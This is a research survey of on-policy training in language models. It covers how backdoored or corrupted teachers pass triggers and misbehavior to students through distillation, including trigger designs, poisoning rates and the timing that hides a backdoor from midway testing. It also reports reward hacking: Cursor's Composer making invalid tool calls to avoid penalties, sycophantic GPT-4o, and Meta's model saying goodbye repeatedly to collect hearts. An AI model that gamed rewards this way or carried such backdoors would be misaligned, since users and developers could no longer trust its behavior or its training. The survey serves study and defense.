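He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, doubted that the problem was serious. They had language models continue opening passages taken from either real text or the model's own output. Starting from real text improved the continuations by about 1% or less on their main quality and diversity measures, and the benefit did not clearly grow as the opening passage lengthened from 20 to 60 words. The models also produced fairly good text after passages with shuffled words, which suggested that they could recover from errors.

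Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They let a small GPT-2 model write up to 512 tokens and measured its divergence from a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, which stood in for the expert. Accumulated error grew almost as fast as the square of the text's length. It was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation when the model always chose the most likely token, and 39% higher when it sampled at random. The longer texts and different measures may explain part of the disagreement. The expert was also a language model, and its probabilities may be unreliable after strange text.

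Tasks with a right answer at every step give clearer evidence. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3 32B almost always got the first turn right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They counted a new answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose.

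Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after one containing errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to pursue the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. The history also left out their earlier reasoning, which may have made each turn more independent. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so it doesn't prove that on-policy training fixed the problem.

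Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, sometimes fail because they copy their own earlier output. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes small models that repeat a tool call right after seeing it fail. Replacing the text of the failed call with a description of the error eliminated exact repeats when the model always chose its most likely output.

In longer tasks, agents sometimes persist in errors and sometimes recover from them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover. *When to Intervene?*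 (2026) examined 727 runs with errors, some of which succeeded. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks may make both recovery and success more likely, so recovery may not explain the whole difference.

DAgger itself also helps language models. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models to fix software bugs. The student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher took turns at random, with the teacher acting less often over time, and the student learned to copy the teacher's action at every state. The four-billion-parameter student solved 27.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 23.4% for on-policy distillation, the strongest alternative tested. One likely reason is that a weak student working alone often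 fails early, which leaves the teacher labeling runs that can no longer succeed.

On this evidence, current models fall between the extremes in the worked example. They often recover from errors, but not reliably enough to make task length irrelevant.

### Why on-policy updates stay close to the starting model

*RL's Razor* showed experimentally that on-policy training also keeps a model closer to its starting point. To explain this, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with rewards of 0 or 1, the policy gradient converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. The proof assumes that the family of policies is convex, meaning that it contains any mixture of two of its policies. This assumption is a simplification for neural networks.

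Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and two correct answers, B and C, 30% and 10% of the time. Rewarding correctness removes the wrong answer and keeps the ratio between B and C, so the model gives B 75% of the time and C 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Supervised training on demonstrations that always use C also makes the model always correct, but moves it further from the starting model. It then gives C 100% of the time, with a divergence of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3.

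In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot its old tasks. It explained 96% of the variation in small image classifiers and 71% in language models. They also trained a classifier on labels chosen to reach perfect accuracy with the least divergence, and it forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Forgetting less therefore depends on which answers the model learns, and sampling from the model is one way to find answers close to its own.

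Forgetting seems to depend on the states used in training as well as on how far the model moves. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a small experiment in which supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation moved a model almost equally far by another measure of distance, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance after fine-tuning and 95% after distillation. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simplified model that even correct demonstrations can cause forgetting when the learner also copies their style.

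The theorem also applies when the reward is corrupted. If a corrupted checker accepts only the attacker's response, the nearest fully successful policy gives that response every time. On-policy training would still tend to preserve unrelated skills, which could make the attack harder to notice. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' backdoor, which left math scores almost unchanged.

### What a corrupted labeler gains

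DAgger's bound also doesn't require a good expert. If the cost is disagreement with the expert, u is at most 1 and disagreements grow linearly with length, even when the expert is malicious. On-policy training repairs unintentional errors because a trustworthy labeler labels the states the model reaches. If the labeler is corrupted, the model learns from corrupted labels in those same states.

The worked example therefore also applies to an attack, with ordinary behavior as the error. Suppose a model has learned an attacker's behavior from fixed examples and has a 1% chance at each step of lapsing into its ordinary behavior. If it never returns to the attacker's behavior, it behaves normally for an average of 10.9 of 50 steps. A corrupted labeler that receives those lapses can train the model to resume the attack, which would reduce the average to about 0.5 steps.

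How much the labeler gains depends on what the label can do. The next table combines Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods with the two-response example. Its last two columns are inferences.

| Method | Earlier steps come from | Action to learn comes from | Can the labeler correct the student's lapses? | Can the labeler teach a rare action quickly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's runs | Teacher | Teacher | No | Yes |
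| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | Yes, usually with one score per run | No |
| On-policy distillation with reverse KL | Student | Student | Yes, at every token | No |
| DAgger | Student and teacher | Teacher | Yes, at every step | Yes |

DAgger would give a malicious teacher both advantages, because the teacher writes the correct action even if the student would almost never choose it. A user who gives a few hundred ratings gains much less, because the ratings cover only that user's conversations. Coverage matters little if the attacker wants one false sentence or one insecure line of code, but it should matter most for an agent that must pursue a hidden aim over many steps.

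The effect may be smaller because self-conditioning could keep a harmful response going without the labeler's help, and because Foster and colleagues' result implies that offline imitation may get only slightly worse as responses get longer. In experiments by Rando and Tramèr and by Guo and colleagues, backdoors spread to new requests better after PPO or GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning, but these experiments measured transfer between prompts, not persistence along a response.

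Distillation allows a direct test. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) have already used a backdoored teacher to label a student's own rollouts in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* A full comparison would train one student on the teacher's responses and another on its own rollouts, with the same teacher and triggered prompts. Researchers would then insert a stretch of normal behavior into a long triggered response and measure how often each student returned to the attack. If coverage helps a corrupted labeler as it helps an honest one, the student trained on its own rollouts should return more often, and the gap between the two students should grow with the length of the task.

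## Distillation with a compromised teacher

On-policy distillation trains a student toward a fixed teacher's token probabilities on the student's own responses. It is popular partly because it takes little compute. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduced the Qwen3 team's finding that the method can match reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute. Fu, Huang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe the method or a close variant.

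With this method, the developer never trains on text the teacher wrote. A backdoor in the teacher could still reach the student through the teacher's probabilities, which carry much more information than a rating.

### Labels on words the student did not write

The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the positions in the student's own response:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

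Here π<sub>T</sub> is the teacher and y<sub>&lt;t</sub> is everything the student wrote before position t. Forward KL, an alternative, weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability for the token instead of the student's. If p and q are the student's and teacher's probabilities at one position, reverse KL pushes the logit of token v by

$$p(v)\Big[\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big].$$

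Suppose a reply can open with only three words, the student has written "Sorry", and a backdoored teacher strongly favors "Sure". The table shows how much each method pushes each word's logit. The units differ between methods, so values can be compared only within a column.

| First word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Thumbs-down on "Sorry" | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
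| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.80 |
| Perhaps | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Sure | 0.01 | 0.80 | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.79 |

A thumbs-up would only have made "Sorry" more likely. A thumbs-down makes it less likely and raises the other words in proportion to their current probabilities, so "Sure" gains a ninth as much as "Perhaps". With reverse KL, "Sure" gains a third as much as "Perhaps". The teacher's probabilities also set the level each word moves toward. "Perhaps" settles at 10%, while "Sure" keeps rising toward 80% even if the student never writes it.

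Full probabilities take a lot of compute and storage, so many developers use a shortcut. In the sampled-token version, the teacher scores only the token the student wrote, and the reward is log q − log p for that token. The average push is the same as with full probabilities, but in this example about 70% of the push toward "Sure" comes from the 1% of draws in which the student writes it. In the top-k version, the loss covers only a short list of tokens, usually the k with the highest probability under the student.

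### The same model with more in its context

In the standard form of on-policy self-distillation, described in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), the hint that the model gets as its own teacher is the reference solution to the problem. If c(x) is the teacher's context and θ₀ the starting weights, which stay frozen in the teacher, the teacher's probabilities are

$$q_t(\cdot)=\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid c(x),\,y_{<t}).$$

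*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists several kinds of privileged information besides reference solutions: notes from earlier attempts, system prompts, source documents and written descriptions of skills. An attacker could use any of these to compromise the teacher even if its weights are clean, although the paper doesn't discuss attacks.

The context can be very short. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, trained Qwen3 models on competition math with solutions that averaged 657 tokens. Replacing the solution with its final answer changed the average score by less than 0.2 points for the models with four and eight billion parameters, and lowered it by 1.8 points for a smaller model. An attacker might therefore need to change only a number. Unlike STaR with rationalization, this method can train on a response that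 doesn't end in the recorded answer.

Other results suggest that a false answer might do little. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, a hint of about 18 tokens that named only the type of problem worked slightly better than the full solution for the two larger models, so much of the benefit may come from something other than the answer. According to *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher given an unrelated solution and a teacher given a blank were about equally close to a correctly informed teacher, so accidentally mixing up two solutions may be fairly harmless. A wrong solution written for the specific problem could have more effect. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) argues that context is riskier the more it presupposes the solution, because the student may memorize it.

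Developers can also give the teacher and student different contexts as a defense. In *SecOPD* (2026), the student's prompt contains an injected instruction and the teacher's doesn't.

### The same loss, with different writers

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, came much closer than the studies of preference learning to isolating how an attack depends on who wrote the responses. They fine-tuned a teacher to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a certain rare word and to behave normally otherwise. The word fitted naturally into the prompt. In a harmless version of the task, for example, the triggered prompt mentioned an orchid where the clean one mentioned a flower.

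The teacher and student both started from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The student started clean and trained once on about 10,000 prompts, 2% of which contained the trigger. It wrote its own responses in the on-policy version and trained on responses the teacher had already written in the three offline versions. The false-trigger rate is the share of requests without the trigger that still produced the unwanted behavior.

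| Method | Writer | What the student learns from | Attack success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | Student | Full probabilities, reverse KL | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 |
| Offline reverse KL | Teacher | Full probabilities, reverse KL | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 |
| Offline forward KL | Teacher | Full probabilities, forward KL | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 |
| Imitation | Teacher | The teacher's text | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 |

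The first two rows differ only in who wrote the responses, and the attack success rate was 36 percentage points higher when the student wrote them. On-policy sampling therefore helped the attacker here, although it protects against a rater. The false-trigger rate was equally high in both rows, so the loss is a more likely cause of false triggers than on-policy sampling. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the error bars are wide and the percentages are consistent with only 40 test prompts in each of three runs. Fu and colleagues made this comparison with one pair of models and one kind of target.

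In broader tests, the on-policy attack succeeded 32% to 72% of the time across four pairs of models when 0.5% of prompts contained the trigger. The largest pair had a 32-billion-parameter teacher. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, the attack also worked for harmless target behaviors. Students switched to the wrong label on more than 90% of triggered movie reviews and answered in the style of a pirate 69% to 77% of the time.

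To test whether the backdoor formed because the teacher reinforced harmful responses that the student occasionally wrote by chance, Fu and colleagues deleted every harmful rollout before the update. The backdoor still formed, and its strength rose with the share of triggered prompts much as before. Similarly, in the three-word example, the teacher makes "Sure" more likely even though the reply it is scoring opens with "Sorry".

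They then changed the teacher's probabilities directly, averaging its log-probabilities for each triggered prompt and its clean twin and using the result for both. If the teacher in the example gave "Sure" 80% with the trigger and 1% without it, both prompts would now get about 18%. The student could no longer learn any difference between them, and the gap between its behavior with and without the trigger fell almost to zero. Reversing the difference for half the pairs, without changing its size, also weakened the backdoor, and in some cases made the trigger suppress the behavior it was meant to cause.

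The team's defense approximates this averaging without knowing the trigger. It replaces rare words in each prompt with synonyms and gives the teacher both versions. Wherever the teacher's probabilities for the two versions differ by more than a threshold, the student learns from those for the version with synonyms. At the recommended threshold, attack success fell to 15.0%, compared with 30.8% for an older method that deletes words that seem out of place.

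Stricter thresholds make the student worse at following instructions. It scored 78.1% on a test of this skill at the loosest threshold, 71.3% at the recommended one and 55.7% at the strictest, where the attack success rate was 6.7%. The defense also targets exactly the kind of trigger the team had designed, so it would probably miss one made of common words or a writing style.

### Ten triggered prompts, many passes

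Luo and colleagues studied a setting where a developer would have good reason to trust the teacher. Their backdoored teachers refused ordinary harmful requests more reliably than the students, so distillation made the students look safer. A Qwen2.5 student with three billion parameters complied with 33% of ordinary harmful requests before training and only 2% to 5% after eight passes through the data. The data contained 1,000 clean prompts and 10 to 100 copies with the trigger, and the loss covered the student's 16 most likely tokens.

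With 10 triggered prompts and a teacher of the same size, attack success was 2.4% after eight passes, 45% after 12, and about 67% after 16. A developer who tested the model halfway through, even with the correct trigger, would have concluded that the backdoor hadn't transferred.

With few triggered prompts, the attack worked less well when the teacher was larger than the student. With 30 triggered prompts and eight passes, a 3-billion-parameter teacher produced 66% attack success in a student of its own size and 0.8% in a student half that size. But the smaller student reached 81% after 16 passes, and with 100 triggered prompts its attack success after eight passes was higher than the larger student's (98% against 75%). A size difference seems to delay the transfer more than limit it.

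The choice of loss also changed the timing. The next table shows attack success when the teacher scored the student's top 16 tokens, when it scored only the sampled token, and when the researchers also clipped large rewards, a method they call Lazy Defense.

| Teacher → student | Triggered prompts | Passes | Top 16 tokens | Sampled token | Sampled token, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 10 | 12 | 44.7% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
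| 3B → 3B | 30 | 8 | 66.1% | 35.7% | 14.0% |
| 3B → 3B | 30 | 12 | 73.2% | 67.2% | 47.7% |
| 3B → 1.5B | 50 | 12 | 91.3% | 18.6% | 1.0% |
| 3B → 1.5B | 50 | 16 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 20.2% |
| 7B → 3B | 50 | 14 | 66.6% | 5.8% | 0.3% |

Clipping caps the size of the reward log q − log p, whether it is positive or negative. In the three-word example, the reward would be 4.4 for writing "Sure" and 0.1 for "Perhaps", so a cap of 1 would reduce the first to 1 and leave the second unchanged. Clipping doesn't require knowing the trigger, and the students still learned to refuse ordinary harmful requests. But the cap never changes a reward's sign, so every update still moves the student toward the teacher. Luo and colleagues say clipping can delay the backdoor but doesn't reliably prevent it.

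### A threshold in vision-language models

*As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as the orchid example, studies models that take images as input. The trigger is a faint patch of texture in a picture, and the target is a refusal to describe the picture or answer a question about it. The backdoor transferred abruptly as the share of images with the trigger rose. For one seven-billion-parameter LLaVA student with a teacher of the same size, attack success was zero when up to 5% of the images had the trigger, 3.9% at 7.5% and 99.1% at 10%. For a Qwen pair, attack success at 7.5% averaged 66.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 57.6. A spread that large is possible only if the backdoor formed almost completely in two runs and hardly at all in the third.

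The study derives this pattern from the loss. Let p be the total probability the student gives to tokens that begin or continue a refusal, and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Let h be the same quantity for the teacher, with a correction for how each model divides probability among the tokens within a group. The push on z is

$$p(1-p)(h-z).$$

This is the factor from the two-response example, multiplied by how far the teacher is from the student. When p starts very low, the training needed to get the backdoor started is roughly proportional to 1/[p(h − z)], using the starting values. If the teacher refuses with probability 0.9 and the correction is zero, a student that starts at 0.001 needs about 7.5 times as much training as one that starts at 0.01. The larger gap between teacher and student only slightly offsets the lower starting probability.

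Once refusals become more common in the student's rollouts, the teacher scores more positions inside a refusal, and learning accelerates. Offline training on the teacher's text skipped this slow start, so the backdoor appeared earlier and grew more gradually. These offline baselines used imitation or forward KL, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of which model wrote the text from the effect of the loss.

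When Fu and colleagues removed every response containing a refusal, attack success in offline training fell substantially, because the backdoor spread mainly through the teacher's text. In on-policy distillation, the attack still succeeded 78% to 99.7% of the time across six pairs of models. The derivation predicts this because the push depends on the probability of refusing, not on whether the student has refused.

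In a final experiment, the attacker controlled only the teacher. The researchers trained it to respond normally while assigning up to 20% probability to refusal tokens when a faint texture covered the whole image. Students trained on clean public images still acquired a weaker form of the backdoor. The design was based partly on the idea that natural images contain some of the same texture, but the researchers say the mechanism is unclear.

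### Why the attack looked fast, slow or sudden

Token overlap, the extent to which the teacher's likely tokens are already likely under the student, could reconcile the three studies. A top-16 loss does not directly raise the probability of a token outside the student's top 16. Such a token gains probability only when other tokens lose it, and only in proportion to its own small probability. Luo and colleagues measured how often the teacher and student agreed on the most likely token in triggered responses. With 10 triggered prompts, agreement rose slowly during the first eight passes while attack success barely changed, and then both rose quickly. This is a correlation in one pair of models, and the same learning could have caused both increases.

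The vision-language study came closer to a direct test by changing which tokens the loss covered. With the student's 10 most likely tokens, attack success passed 90% only after 400 steps with 12.5% of the images triggered, while with the teacher's 10 most likely tokens, 100 steps and 2.5% were enough. But the student trained on the teacher's tokens also refused every clean image, so it had learned to refuse without learning the trigger. The low overlap seems to slow the attack but also help keep it selective.

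Low overlap can come from the training itself. Before distillation, when the trigger had no effect yet, Luo and colleagues' three-billion-parameter student complied with 32.5% of the triggered requests. After four passes with 10 triggered prompts, that had fallen to 2.5%. The 1,000 clean prompts probably taught the student to refuse everything, and the triggered ones then had to reverse this. In the orchid study, most of the clean prompts seem to have been ordinary instructions, which would teach refusal much less, and the loss covered the whole vocabulary. The loss also covered the whole vocabulary in the vision-language study's main experiments, but the target behavior, refusing to describe a picture, was extremely rare in the student at the start.

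The number of triggered rollouts explains less of the difference in attack success than overlap does. In the orchid study, about 50 triggered rollouts produced attack success of 32% to 72%, while about 80 in Luo and colleagues' experiment produced 2%. The two experiments also differed in learning rate and batch size, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

Monitoring the overlap between the teacher's and student's high-probability tokens wouldn't expose an attack. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that this overlap, measured on the student's own text, also grows when honest distillation succeeds.

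### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The backdoor studies included at least some inputs related to the target behavior. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass through data that has no visible connection to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers tell the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats, and have it write something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They filter out any reference to the animal and fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on what remains. The student then names the teacher's favorite animal more often than before when asked for its own.

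Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the models' shared starting point. A simplified version of the argument supposes that the teacher's weights differ from the starting weights by a small step d, and that a matrix J records how the outputs for some input change with the weights. The student starts without the step. Training it to match the teacher's outputs on that input, with a squared loss and a small learning rate η, moves its weights by approximately ηJᵀJd. The part of this movement that points toward the teacher is proportional to

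$$d^\top(\eta J^\top J d)=\eta\,\|Jd\|^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This argument covers only one small training step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) extends the evidence to many steps, but only in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

Later work disagrees about what the effect requires. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to training with LoRA adapters. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found it when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model. They then varied what the teacher and student had in common. For students trained on the teacher's numbers, the table gives the share of runs in which the student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control,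 and the typical increase in the animal's probability in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia) | 18% | 1.9 |
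| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer is therefore possible without a shared origin, but a shared origin made it much stronger when the student saw only the teacher's text. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports substantially weaker transfer between different models. Some of the largest effects between different Pythia models came from long training that also damaged the student's command of language.

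On-policy distillation depended less on the teacher and student sharing an origin. Tang and colleagues had students continue passages of ordinary text, removed passages and continuations that mentioned the teacher's preferred animal, and had the teacher score the rest. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In their comparison of small Pythia models, students whose teacher came from the same model had no consistent advantage.

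Much of this transfer was visible in the teacher's token probabilities, though not in the text. Tokens related to the animal appeared among the teacher's 10 most likely choices over a hundred times as often as in the original model. When the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from a top-10 loss, the transfer dropped sharply, though some remained between copies of the same model. A developer could apply the same remedy to another trait, but would first have to guess what it was.

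Testing the teacher doesn't fully reveal what it will pass on, either. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to train the preference into their teachers. When they moved the statement about bears from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher was about as biased as before, but the student acquired much less of the bias.

Broader misbehavior can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for bears. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teachers to give bad responses to one kind of request, such as requests for medical advice, which made the teachers misbehave on other topics too. The researchers then used benign prompts to distill each teacher into a clean copy of the original model. The next table shows how often a Llama student gave coherent but harmful or false responses. The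 original model did so 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training method | 1,200 varied everyday prompts | 7,500 math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Off-policy distillation, full probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation, sampled token only | 67.2% | 24.5% |

On-policy distillation did not transfer more misbehavior than off-policy distillation here, although it did in the orchid study. But here the on-policy label carried less information, because the teacher scored only the tokens the student wrote, and the behavior had no trigger. How much on-policy training adds to the risk from a bad teacher therefore seems to depend on the setup. The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of method, and students trained on math problems picked up much less of the misbehavior.

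Filtering also failed in a test with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Askin and colleagues discarded misaligned rollouts before each update, keeping 80% to 85% of the data, but the student became just as misaligned after three passes.

In another experiment, one model scored responses that another had written. When the teacher had been trained to misbehave while tutoring on medicine, the student misbehaved 52.8% of the time if that teacher had also written the responses, and 51.7% if a model trained on bad sports summaries had written them. When the sports model was the teacher and the medical model wrote the responses, the rate was 12.8%. By contrast, a well-behaved teacher restored misaligned students to nearly their original behavior, even when the responses it scored matched the bad examples that had corrupted them.

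## Repeated retraining on the outputs that users select

A company with a popular chatbot can train each new version on users' reactions to the previous version's outputs. In distillation the teacher is usually fixed, but here it changes with each version. A bias in what users select can therefore build up from version to version, even if every user is honest.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

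OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a rollback on Monday, and restoring the previous version took about 24 hours.

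The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One was an additional reward based on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the ratings from those of the other changes, which involved memory and fresher data.

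A modest new reward could have a large effect. Suppose flattery loses one point on the primary reward and gains three points on user ratings, which have weight w. The net reward for flattery is then 3w − 1, so training discourages flattery if w is below one third and encourages it if w is above.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions on randomly assigned users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. Its A/B tests count thumbs-ups, among other things, so they partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to get.

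### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta had a similar problem with "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a chatbot's messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
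|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When training gave hearts the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had shown no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Filtering its training data barely reduced this bias against refusals, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counter it.

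The researchers suggested using the heart predictor to block releases that users would like less, since its scores for ten earlier model versions correlated closely (0.95) with the hearts those versions received. They recommended combining it with other checks because, used alone, it would have let through the version that kept saying goodbye.

Another Meta team decided against using predicted thumbs-ups as a direct reward. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The thumbs-up predictor generally agreed with annotators about which version was better, but it had several biases that reinforcement learning could exploit:

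- Users often skip a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the predictor favors long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor can score the type of conversation and ignore the quality of the response.
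- The predictor gives too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns.

The team kept the predictor as an additional score for choosing training examples. It was cautious partly because version 12 had failed. A reward model trained on user traffic scored that version's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal chats did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long live test, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign. The next three versions restored the upward trend.

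People made the corrections in the process that Nie and colleagues call self-correcting. For example, emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, then fell after the team changed its instructions to annotators and its mix of training data.

Sycophancy can also score well on longer-term measures of satisfaction, such as whether users return. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, tested rewards for a mental-health chatbot on simulated users. Selecting responses only by how likely the user was to agree produced 95% of the predicted gain in returning users that came from a balanced mix of 26 signals. Rewards of this kind also led the simulated users to write shorter messages with fewer signs of distress, which the researchers interpret as users disclosing less rather than feeling better.

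Averages can also hide harm to a small group. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, average satisfaction would have revealed little about the 2% of simulated users who received harmful encouragement.

### A new version every five hours

Meta released a new version of its character model about once a month. Cursor can update Composer, its coding model, much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and releases the new version if it passes a set of tests.

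In A/B tests, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. But the model learned two ways to avoid negative rewards.

Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The two-response example suggests how this could happen even though the invalid calls earned no reward. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, and training makes them less likely. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the invalid calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

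The model also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate would have dropped steeply.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain than simulated tests do, because people with work to finish notice when the model fails. That is plausible for a bad edit, but in both of these cases the reward rule kept users' dissatisfaction from counting against the behavior, and engineers had to change the rule.

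### How an unrewarded trait spreads

Nobody at Meta wanted the model to say goodbye more often. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this kind of side effect with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread under selection. Let s(y) measure how much of a trait response y shows, and let g(y) be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

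$$\Delta\bar{s}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(s(y),\,g(y)\big).$$

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The trait doesn't have to cause the gain.

Suppose Meta had simply retrained its model to imitate the messages that received hearts. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one, so g would be 2 for them. If they started at 0.72% of responses, the covariance would be 0.72% × (2 − 1), and one round would raise their share to 1.44%. If users kept reacting in the same way, another round would raise it to 2.88%. (Meta trained its model differently, so the similarity to the 2.8% in the table is a coincidence.)

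The hitchhiking study illustrates this with a small artificial policy that chooses among 16 actions for each of 512 prompts. GRPO rewarded a hidden quality of the actions. Each action also had a trait that was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. Traits with a positive correlation became more common, and those with a negative correlation became rarer. If no sampled response shows a trait, its covariance with the reward is zero, so selection alone cannot spread it. Other kinds of on-policy training are likewise limited to responses the policy can produce.

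The equation also suggests another explanation for a result from Nie and colleagues. They removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, yet the average number per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying and amplifying emojis in the conversation history. Earlier versions of a model write much of that history, so copying would be another way for one version to pass a habit to the next. But responses with emojis may also have warmer wording, which could still affect the score after the emojis were removed. Hitchhiking would then produce the same rise, and the experiment doesn't distinguish it from copying.

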